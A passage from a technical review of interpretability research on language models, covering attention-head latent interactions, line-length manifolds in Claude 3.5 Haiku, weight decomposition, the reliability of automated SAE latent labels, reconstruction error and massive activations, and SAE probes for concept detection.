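where fᵢ is the strength of latent i on the current token, gⱼ is the strength of latent j on the earlier token, and mᵢⱼ depends on the head and the two latents' directions. PolySAE's sum over pairs of latents has a similar form, but there the researchers chose to add the products, whereas here they follow from the model's own design.

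In the Sally example, the relevant heads gave high scores to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the latents for names of aunts and uncles from this calculation, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of Sally.

In another example, the answer depended on which attention heads carried the information. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the graph led back to fairly similar latents on the word "banana", and the differences between them did not explain the answers. But the combination of "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" latent and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer to the yellow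 question changed to "No".

This fills a large gap, though not completely. Tokens compete for a head's attention, so a high attention score does not guarantee a high attention weight, and the method cannot automatically find the important competitors. Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoder with an SAE at every layer to keep track of which heads were involved. As a result, effects through the layers of neurons are no longer linear, and a measured effect may hold only for one prompt.

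The lists of pairs can also be long. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space in which an attention head compares tokens into a few interpretable parts, each with few dimensions.

### How a model tracks the length of a line

Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the line breaks, a model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line.

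The researchers used an attribution graph to find a family of ten latents that represent the number of characters so far in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Accurate labels for these latents could still suggest a set of separate ranges. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed one continuous twisting curve, called a feature manifold. Six dimensions contained 95 percent of the variance in these averages. Replacing the activation's position in those dimensions with the position for another count was enough to change where the model broke the line.

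A single direction would have looked adequate, because a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. But the model has to compare the count with the line width, and a straight line is poorly suited to that. Multiplying a position on one line by a position on another gives a number that keeps growing, with no peak when the two match. Positions on a circle behave differently. If the count is at angle i and the width at angle k, multiplying their coordinates and adding the results gives

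cos k cos i + sin k sin i = cos(k − i)

which is highest when the count equals the width. An attention head can also rotate the counts forward slightly before comparing them, so that the score peaks a few characters before the end of the line.

Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but its heads work this way. In the original activations, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's transformation, the similarity was almost 1 when the width was slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

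A single head cannot measure the remaining space, because its outputs for 5 and 17 characters are similar. The model combines several heads with different rotations, which together distinguish all the distances that matter. Near the end of the network, it represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

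The ten latents and the curve describe the same representation, but the curve makes the computation much simpler to explain. A head's behaviour is one rotation when described with the curve, but a long list of interactions between particular counts and particular widths when described with latents. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of reading the list a "complexity tax". They also acknowledge that they probably would not have found the curve without the latents. They had made little progress with probes at first, partly because they did not yet know which quantities the model represented separately.

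A model may not need a shape that fits its activations well. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a study of fine-tuning models towards particular shapes, fitted an idealized helix to character counts. The helix explained 69 percent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but 18 percent when the range extended to 300. Removing the helix's dimensions at one layer hardly affected line breaking within the shorter range, though errors grew as the lines got wider. Other dimensions or layers may have carried enough information to do the task.

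### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Activations are the results of a model's computation, and weights are the fixed numbers the model uses to compute them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarizes the case for studying the weights directly: if training stores a model's mechanisms in its weights, researchers should look for those mechanisms there.

Early versions of this approach required too much compute for anything but tiny models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute required and made the method less sensitive to its settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

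Their method splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces called subcomponents:

Wx ≈ u₁(v₁ · x) + u₂(v₂ · x) + …

Each subcomponent measures the activation x along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u, so unlike a latent's direction, it specifies an operation. Training favours subcomponents that the model rarely needs. It also requires that removing the unneeded ones in any combination, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible, has little effect on the output. Without this requirement, the method could create a separate subcomponent for every input, and these would reveal nothing about how the model works.

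The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. With only those subcomponents, the model predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. With standard training, the decomposition gave better predictions than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This clear lead disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objectives, but the transcoders did well mainly on the objective they were trained for.

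The supposedly unneeded subcomponents also mattered. Removing the most harmful combination found by a 20-step search did moderate damage, and removing the one found by a 320-step search made the output almost unrelated to the original. Fourteen subcomponents were enough to reproduce the model's prediction of a closing angle bracket under ordinary conditions, but they failed completely in the adversarial test. A graph built to pass that test on a slightly shorter prompt had 162 subcomponents.

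Each subcomponent is linear, so thresholds and multiplications happen between subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on those steps. Their method describes more of the computation than a list of latents does, but not yet all of it.

### Features as parts of an explanation

Supporters of features can reply that nobody meant a list of them to be a complete explanation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a two-step approach, in which researchers first find features and then work out the circuits that connect them. On this view, a list of latents doesn't need to include the computation, because the second step is meant to describe it.

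This is a good defence of the list, and the line-length study supports it, since the latents led the researchers to the mechanism. But the defence makes the explanation depend on the circuits, which are still incomplete. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Correction terms make an attribution graph's output match the model's exactly, but they do not show that the graph and the model use the same mechanism.

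Bushnaq and colleagues add that an attribution graph, including the kind they build, is not enough to calculate the model's output. It shows how strongly one node influenced another on a prompt, but not the function that relates them. For 3 + 4, a graph might show that cos a contributed 0.25 to the result. To predict the model's output for 3 + 1, someone would need to know that this contribution was cos a multiplied by cos b.

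Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. Many of the strongest were between latents that are never active together, so they had no effect on the model's behaviour. Weighting each connection by how often its latents occur together made the results easier to interpret but changed which connections seemed important. Researchers can now produce graphs faster than they can explain them. When Anthropic publicly released its graph-building tools, it included examples that its researchers had not yet analysed.

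A good account of a computation should predict what happens in new cases, and the line-length account does this better than most. After finding one head that compared counts with widths, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others existed. They also noticed that some counting heads responded to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminum example without changing the line length disrupted the prediction of a line break. But they could plot the curve because they knew which number to measure. Most features in a language model have no such number, and for those they still relied on latents and graphs.

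## What do highlighted tokens and short labels leave out?

A researcher reading an attribution graph mostly reads the labels on its latents, and nobody checks most of those labels by hand. So an explanation built from the graph can be wrong because a label is wrong, even if the connections are right.

### How researchers write and score labels

Automated interpretation began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read excerpts along with the neuron's activity on each token, then wrote a short label. A model given only the label guessed the neuron's activity on each token, and the score measured how closely the guesses followed the real activity. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, just over 1,000 neurons, or about a third of 1 percent,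 had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test to the labels GPT-4 was most confident about. It checked whether each neuron was active on all the text its label described and on nothing else, and whether the neuron affected how the model used the concept in the label. Even these labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no effect on how the model used the concepts.

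Researchers have since moved from neurons to the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things. Labelling has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that an open model could label 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a typical modern version of the process to 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. They collected 20 excerpts per latent, five from each quarter of its range of strengths, to include weak activity. Three language models each supplied a label, and they scored every label in three ways. In detection, a model reads the label and decides which excerpts it fits, from a mixture of excerpts where the latent is active and random ones where it is not. In fuzzing, the model tries to tell correctly highlighted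 tokens from randomly highlighted ones. The third score compares the label with the excerpts numerically, without a judge.

The detection score is usually

score = ½ × (share of active excerpts accepted + share of inactive excerpts rejected)

so guessing gives about 0.5. If the model accepts 9 of 10 active excerpts and rejects 8 of 10 inactive ones, the label scores 0.85.

The choice of inactive excerpts limits what a detection score can measure. Suppose a latent labeled "watermelons" is active only on passages that mention watermelons, but on just a fifth of them. If the inactive excerpts are chosen at random, almost none will mention watermelons, so the label can still score close to 1. Although a high detection score is good evidence that a label fits the excerpts, it is weak evidence that the latent is active wherever the label applies.

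### Excerpts from one kind of text

The excerpts themselves can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, using questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who saw only one of these sets could have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the others.

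Other neurons gave results similar to neuron 221's. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences, but in only 14 percent of randomly chosen sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82 percent of their top sets. A clear pattern in the strongest excerpts is therefore not enough to show that the model uses a direction to represent anything.

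Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar. Some patterns did extend across a whole collection. In the novels, 27 percent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, meaning the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction. The figure was 23 percent in one of the Wikipedia sets, but only 7 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in both collections.

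One precaution is to use several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a diverse collection makes the illusion less likely, especially for neurons that predict one particular next token, but acknowledges that a neuron's strongest excerpts could still all come from one kind of text.

SAE latents may be less prone to this illusion because they are not random directions, but their labels can have a similar problem. Ronge and colleagues examined a latent in Llama 3.1 8B labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It also activated on a photographer's "exposure" settings. When they suppressed the latent, the model stopped using the word "exposure" in a passage about cameras. The latent seems to respond to all senses of the word, but the label covers only some of them.

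### Tokens missing from the stored excerpts

A large collection of text can still lack the words that would reveal a latent's pattern. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that can run its own tests on a latent. One test places each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary into a very short text and records which ones activate the latent.

The public website Neuronpedia had 45 excerpts for latent 1830 in layer 18, and most of the activity was on the English word "the". The scan found 22 active tokens, none of which appeared in those excerpts. They included "InThe", "inthe", and the Italian words "nel", "nella" and "nei", which mean "in the". Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew were also active. The latent evidently has something to do with being in a place, in several languages, which would be very hard to guess from excerpts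 where it is mostly active on "the".

The agent's most specific label described only the Italian words. It still scored a perfect 1 on both tests, because sentences written to fit the label activated the latent and sentences that nearly fit did not. Neither test lowers the score of a label that is too narrow, such as this one, which left out the English words that also activate the latent.

Scanning single tokens can also miss patterns that depend on context the scan doesn't include. The first scan found no active tokens for latent 3450 in the same layer, so the agent put "Despite" before every token and scanned again. This time 39 tokens activated the latent, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance".

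Overall, stored excerpts were the better starting point. On 100 latents, the agent's final labels scored 91.4 percent on predicting activity when it started from Neuronpedia's excerpts and 88.5 percent when it started from a scan. Scanning for a single latent processed 87 percent fewer tokens on average than a pass through Neuronpedia's text, but scanning for all 100 processed 86 percent more because some latents needed many extra scans.

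Excerpts can also hide how often a latent is active. Ronge and colleagues found a latent with a label about climate change that was active on almost 97 percent of all tokens. A display could easily include this percentage beside the label.

### Matching text that a latent ignores

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested directly for the watermelon problem. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its excerpts. To estimate it, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 excerpts, had it write ten new texts with the same property, and counted how many activated the latent.

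They left the label out of the prompt because, if a latent doesn't activate on text written from a label, the problem could be with either the latent or the label. In early trials, adding labels made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many labels were too general and omitted details that were in the excerpts.

The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Across all 2,061 latents in the test, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

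To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had simply written poor imitations, the researchers showed people texts that had failed to activate a latent, without saying where the texts came from. Readers rated 79 percent of them as indistinguishable from the latent's real excerpts, compared with 83 percent for real excerpts themselves.

The 82 latents are about 6 percent of those with high label scores, so most well-labelled latents in this test were reasonably sensitive. That figure may not hold for the whole SAE, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents with too few excerpts and latents that often stopped activating when the excerpts were shortened. Together, these exclusions removed 79 percent of their sample. They also found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity. One known cause of lower sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's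 cases.

### The latent for "sta" but not "state"

A latent with low sensitivity can miss examples according to a simple rule that is missing from its label. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers look for faulty latents and labels in Gemma 2 9B. One researcher compared latents 13143 and 13256. The first was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The second was active only on "state". Together they covered the "sta" words, but the first latent's exception seems arbitrary.

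The label for "state" was accurate, and the excerpts for the other latent did contain words beginning with "sta". The researcher noticed the exception only by reading both sets of excerpts side by side. Detection would probably miss it too, because few random excerpts contain "state". A better test would deliberately include near misses, as Liu and colleagues' agent does when it writes sentences that fall just outside a label. Even then, someone would have to think of trying "state".

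Kim and colleagues' software looks for such pairs by comparing latents with similar directions. The three researchers judged only 18 to 57 of the 16,384 latents to be arbitrary splits of this kind. The true number could be higher, because two latents can divide a concept between them without pointing in similar directions, and the software did not present pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.4.

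### Similar labels, different contexts

Labels rarely indicate how much a latent depends on the surrounding words. Ronge and colleagues compared three latents in Llama whose labels all mention coffee. The latent labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to the word "coffee" almost anywhere, even among scrambled letters.

A second latent, for coffee's "origins, effects, and cultural significance", was only weakly active on "coffee" by itself. It was much more active near a reference to coffee. It was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".

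The third was labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It responded to whatever followed phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not to "coffee" alone. Someone who wanted to detect mentions of coffee might reasonably choose any of the three from their labels, but only the first would work.

The researchers also tested five coffee latents from a single layer. For each label, they listed ten terms that should suit it best, such as "WiFi" and "urban roast bar" for the latent about café culture. The latent with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. This test is somewhat unfair to latents that need context, since the terms appeared without surrounding words such as "cup of". But three latents in different layers, all labeled "references to coffee", also behaved differently on a passage about coffee and had different effects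 when the researchers used them for steering.

Token highlights can reveal some of this dependence on context if every excerpt happens to include the words that matter, but they cannot show what would have happened without those words. To find that out, a researcher needs pairs of texts that differ only in the context, such as the ones about coffee and zebras. The dependence can be perfectly regular, unlike a change in what a direction means. A latent for what someone drinks may work the same way in every text, and the problem is then that its label names two common drinks.

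### Which earlier words caused the activity?

The cause of a latent's activity may lie many words before the highlighted token. CircuitLens, a method from *Circuit Insights*, traces activity back through attention. It works on transcoders, which predict the output of a layer of neurons. For each earlier token and each attention head, it calculates

contribution = attention weight × what the head passes on

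where the second quantity counts only information along the direction the latent reads. If a head gives an earlier word a weight of 0.5 and passes on 6 units in that direction, the word contributes 3.

CircuitLens keeps the tokens with unusually large contributions and hides the rest of the excerpt. It then groups excerpts that involve similar heads and earlier latents. A language model labels each group separately and combines the results, so a latent with several causes does not have to fit one vague description.

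Tracing helps explain latent 619 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose highlighted tokens named various things with no clear common pattern. The traced tokens were earlier mentions of the same things, or words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". The latent seems to respond when a text refers to something the reader can already identify, which depends on the link between two places in the text.

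In larger tests, CircuitLens offered a modest but useful improvement. Its labels, based on excerpts from 24 million tokens of text, were competitive with standard labels based on 2.3 billion tokens, and sometimes better. It also produced far fewer labels that were too vague for a language model to write text that would activate the latent. But it did best with the larger collection, so its labels still depend on the choice of text, though less than standard ones do.

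A companion method, WeightLens, uses the weights instead of excerpts to identify which tokens should activate a latent, then checks those tokens. It works only for latents that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. These made up 59 percent of the latents in GPT-2, 33 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 25 percent in Llama 3.2 1B.

Like the first attribution graphs, CircuitLens takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot show why a head attended to a particular word.

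Latents like number 619 complicate DECODE's overall results. The three researchers' assessments implied that 45 to 51 percent of the latents had good labels. In 5 to 9 percent, the label missed a pattern visible in the excerpts. Nearly all the rest, 43 to 46 percent, counted as noisy, meaning the excerpts had no coherent pattern. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, not the labelling. But a latent can look noisy in highlighted excerpts because its pattern lies in the earlier tokens that caused the activity, or in its effect on the output. Kim and colleagues suggest that latents best described by their output may need a separate category.

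The percentages are also rough. Each researcher classified only about 100 latents by hand, and software extended those judgments to the rest. The software's classifications often differed from a reference set prepared by one of the paper's authors with help from an AI model. Human judgment still added information that the scores lacked, since sorting latents by score alone would have put 58 percent of the noisy ones in the reference set among the well explained.

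### What does the latent change?

Highlighted excerpts can leave a neuron's effects unclear. OpenAI's 2023 announcement gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might prepare the model to capitalize the next word or might help count sentences. The highlights would be identical in both cases.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two ways to label latents by their effects. The first, VocabProj, applies the last step of the model directly to a latent's direction d:

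w = W × normalize(d)

W is the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token. The highest entries of w correspond to the tokens the latent promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses. The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the latent while the model reads 32 random passages and records which next-token scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a label.

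To test a label, the researchers steered the model with the latent it described and with two randomly chosen latents. A judge then picked which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On SAEs for Gemma 2 2B's main activations, the judge was right 49 percent of the time with standard labels, 55 percent with TokenChange labels and 57 percent with VocabProj labels. Standard labels were better for predicting which texts activate a latent.

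Combining excerpts with output tokens worked best on both tests. The best combinations reached about 66 percent on the steering test. On the other test, adding output tokens raised the success rate from about 57 to 67 percent. This suggests that output tokens can also help a language model identify what the excerpts have in common.

The text that activates a latent and the effect of amplifying it can reveal different parts of one function. One latent was active in sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based labels for 100 latents by hand and found them similar for only 41.

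Liu and colleagues found even less overlap. They examined 215 latents for which the agent had found good descriptions of both input and output. In about 29 percent, the two descriptions named the same concept. In 64 percent, the concepts were different but related. For example, one latent responded to "tourism" and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7 percent had no clear connection, such as a latent that responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". The categories are a matter of judgment, and two human raters agreed on only 70 percent of a sample. Still, both studies indicate that a label for what activates a latent is often a poor guide to what the latent does.

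The tokens a latent promotes or suppresses can also reveal inputs that activate it. Some latents appear dead because no stored text activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote short texts using the tokens such latents promote or suppress. These texts activated 62 percent of the dead latents in SAEs for Gemma's main activations, but only 9 percent in SAEs for the output of the neuron layers.

These methods can describe only effects that a list of tokens can express. A latent that tracks position in a text may have no characteristic words. VocabProj also works less well in early layers, probably because later layers transform the direction before it reaches the output. Lists of single tokens can also hide phrases. *Circuit Insights* describes a latent that activates on "on" and mainly helps the model continue with "the basis of".

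### A stricter language for labels

Even with the right evidence, a prose label can be vague or padded with irrelevant detail. Some researchers train free-text descriptions to contain enough information to rebuild an activation. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, instead restricted the language. Programmers use regular expressions, or regexes, to specify patterns of characters. A semantic regex can also refer to meanings:

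| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbol** | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| **Lexeme** | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| **Field** | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" and other colours |
| **Context** | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" |
| **Sequence** | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | A time followed by "p.m." |
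| **Optional part** | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" or "a daisy" |

A regex can combine alternatives and sequences, so it can express interactions that an additive format cannot. For example, `[:symbol AA:]|[:symbol TT:]`, where the vertical bar means "or", completely describes the protein that binds AA and TT but not AT or TA.

Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write semantic regexes for latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The regexes scored about as well as prose labels, even though GPT-4o mini had learned the regex language from a short description and a few examples. They were also more consistent. When the researchers labelled the same latent repeatedly from different excerpts, the regexes were identical 34 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent and 0 percent for two prose methods. This consistency makes duplicates easier to find, though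 some of it comes from having fewer ways to write a label.

In one study, 24 AI experts read labels written as either regexes or prose. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that should not. They did as well or better with regexes than with prose for 9 of 12 latents. For a latent that required "p.m." after a time, everyone who read the regex included "p.m.", but someone who read the prose label described an evening without using it. The researchers had chosen latents for which both labels were accurate, so the study tested how well people understand accurate labels, not how often labels are accurate.

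Short labels sometimes lost useful detail. A latent for days of the week activated much more strongly in full sentences, but its regex, `[:field days of the week:]`, led many participants to write only "Monday". `[:field musician:]` seems to include "guitarist", but the latent responded to the names of famous musicians. The regex language doesn't specify whether "fruit" also matches "Fruit". For a latent that responds to many unrelated things, the regex becomes a long list of alternatives that explains little.

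The language cannot express other patterns at all. It has no symbol for "except", so it cannot directly describe a latent for words beginning with "sta" other than "state". It also cannot record that a latent activates weakly on "coffee" alone and strongly when coffee comes up nearby, or how a latent affects the output. Someone could write "words beginning with 'sta' except 'state'" inside a field, but that would only put a prose label in brackets.

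## How much do linear descriptions leave unexplained, and does it matter in practice?

Even a perfect set of labels would describe only the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the latents almost never add up to the whole activation. Researchers can compute the remainder exactly, but it is much harder to tell what it contains and whether losing it matters in practice.

### Two ways to measure what is missing

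One measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the reconstruction error with how much activations vary in the first place:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

The other measure is how much the model's loss rises when researchers replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and let the later layers run as usual. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

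The two measures can rank SAEs differently. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 64 active latents on a range of language models. Their SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B had an FVU of 0.0004, while those for Gemma 2 2B had an FVU of 0.047, more than 100 times as high. Yet inserting the reconstructions raised Qwen's loss by 0.115 and Gemma's by only 0.089. A rise of 0.115 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 11 percent less probability, which is a surprisingly large effect for an SAE that explains 99.96 percent of the variance.

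### Predicting the error from the activation

Earlier work had found that reconstruction error falls as SAEs get wider, but seems to level off above zero. Engels and colleagues wanted to know what was left. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma and Llama models and fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation. This splits the error in two:

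error = linearly predictable part + the rest

Some of the error might be predictable because an SAE can lack a latent for a feature. Suppose it has no latent for chess, and the chess direction is at right angles to everything else. Whenever a text is about chess, the error contains the activation's whole chess component, and a linear map can pick it out. But if the SAE has a chess latent and rounds weak activity down to zero, the error depends on whether the activity was below the threshold, which a linear map cannot reproduce.

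The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. In wider SAEs with the same number of active latents, the predictable part of the errors was smaller, as expected if it consists largely of features the SAE has not learned yet. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size at every width. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

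Engels and colleagues call the two parts linear and nonlinear error, but the nonlinear part need not consist of curved features. In their account, an SAE's error has three sources: features it has not learned, a "dense" part of the activation that is not a short sum of directions, and mistakes in how the SAE represents the features it has learned. They suspect the nonlinear part is mostly the SAE's own mistakes. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well (FVU of 0.59 versus 0.54), and its latents were slightly harder to label.

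They also tested the method on data where they knew the answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations and added noise either to these activations or to the SAE's output. The method mostly attributed the noise to the correct source. However, a similar test with random directions did not work as expected, even without noise, so the method may depend on properties of real activations that nobody has identified.

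Selecting latents one at a time, each based on what the previous ones left unexplained, reduced the FVU by only 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. This test kept the SAE's directions and number of active latents the same. An SAE normally computes all its latents in a single step, which could in theory miss densely packed features, but the result suggests that this isn't the main problem. If the nonlinear part does consist of the SAE's mistakes, they probably come from its directions or the limit on active latents.

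The best evidence here against the format itself comes from extending the error trend to larger SAEs. The fitted curve for total error levels off above the nonlinear part of the error, so some linearly predictable error would remain however wide the SAE became. On Engels and colleagues' account, this would be the dense part, which a short list of directions cannot express. But the estimate extrapolates well beyond the SAEs that exist.

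### When one direction has nearly all the variance

Many language models produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens, often including the first. They help turn these tokens into attention sinks, which attract attention regardless of what they mean. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few huge values can put most of it along one direction. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, the share was between about 70 and 99.9 percent. If w is this share, then

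FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU in all other directions).

In Qwen, w is about 0.9989, and the SAEs rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly. The FVU was 0.33 in the other directions, which contain nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary text from another, but this adds only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, to the total FVU. For Gemma 2 2B, the figure equivalent to 0.33 was 0.21, so by this measure the reconstruction was better for Gemma, which is consistent with its smaller rise in loss.

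Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In Qwen, the original SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents to help rebuild that direction on tokens with massive activations. Removing it reduced the FVU in the other directions by a third, from 0.33 to 0.22, and reduced the rise in loss from 0.115 to 0.065. In eight other models, the same change reduced the FVU by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent, so this training problem caused very little of their error.

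Massive activations also distorted which latents seemed important. Researchers often rank latents by how much the loss rises when they remove each one. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

For example, an SAE can reconstruct the activation (10, 0) as 10 × (1, 0), or as 6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6), where the vertical parts cancel. Removing the second latent of that pair leaves (5, 3.75), which has a vertical component that the original activation lacked. The latent looks important because removing it breaks the cancellation. Another SAE could use a different pair of tilted directions and reconstruct the activation just as well.

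The strengths sum to 12.5 with the tilted pair and 10 with the single direction, so a penalty on their sum favours the single direction. The SAEs in these experiments limited the number of active latents but did not penalize their strengths. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 6 to 95 percent and hardly changed the reconstruction error. The format did not change, so the problem came from training.

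This does not explain away the earlier results on SAE error. Engels and colleagues got those results with the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the dominant direction typically raised the FVU of these SAEs by only 2 to 5 percent.

### Is the remaining error due to the format?

Across the models, Delisle and Tan's original SAEs left 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Simpler linear descriptions left much more. In GPT-2, for example, the SAE left 14 percent unexplained, while the next 64 directions of greatest variation left 54 percent.

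But the remaining error can be reduced without changing the format. In separate GPT-2 experiments, doubling the number of latents lowered the FVU from 0.149 to 0.131, and doubling the number active on each token lowered it to 0.113. The SAEs were small, with about 3,000 latents at the standard size. A GPT-2 activation has 768 numbers, so a weighted sum of 768 linearly independent directions could reconstruct any activation exactly.

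Reconstruction error measures only how well a short sum of directions approximates the activations, so it cannot rule out that activations are sums of directions. An SAE can nearly always reduce its error by using more latents, which makes the description longer. A position weight matrix, by contrast, cannot express an interaction between letters, whatever its entries are.

### Without noise, how good is good enough?

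In genomics, repeated binding experiments show how much of the variation is noise, so researchers know roughly how well a perfect model would do. Noise sets no such limit for neural networks, because running the same text through the same model gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. So whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is something the model computed.

The model may not use all of it, though. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part, which suggests that later layers use both. This evidence is indirect, because changing an activation can disrupt later layers even if they didn't need the missing information. Engels and colleagues cite one study in which SAE errors did more damage than random changes of the same size, and follow-up work in which the difference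 disappeared once the random changes resembled differences between real activations. SAE errors may therefore do no more damage than other realistic changes of the same size.

Genomics researchers can reasonably stop improving a model when only noise is left. When to stop improving an SAE has to depend on its intended use. In 2025, several teams compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

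### Detecting concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared ordinary probes, which are classifiers fitted to Gemma 2 9B's whole activation, with SAE probes, which use only the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They expected the SAE probes to do well when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

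The researchers found that adding SAE probes to the available methods did not improve the final results when they chose between methods using only validation data. They did this because trying many SAEs and reporting the best one would have made SAEs look better than they are. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The conclusion was the same with scarce or unbalanced data, and SAE probes also did no better than ordinary ones when some training labels were wrong.

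SAE probes also did worse on new kinds of text. One latent was labelled "mentions of living rooms", with no language specified. It scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, where guessing would score 0.5. On French translations, its score fell to 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase at all.

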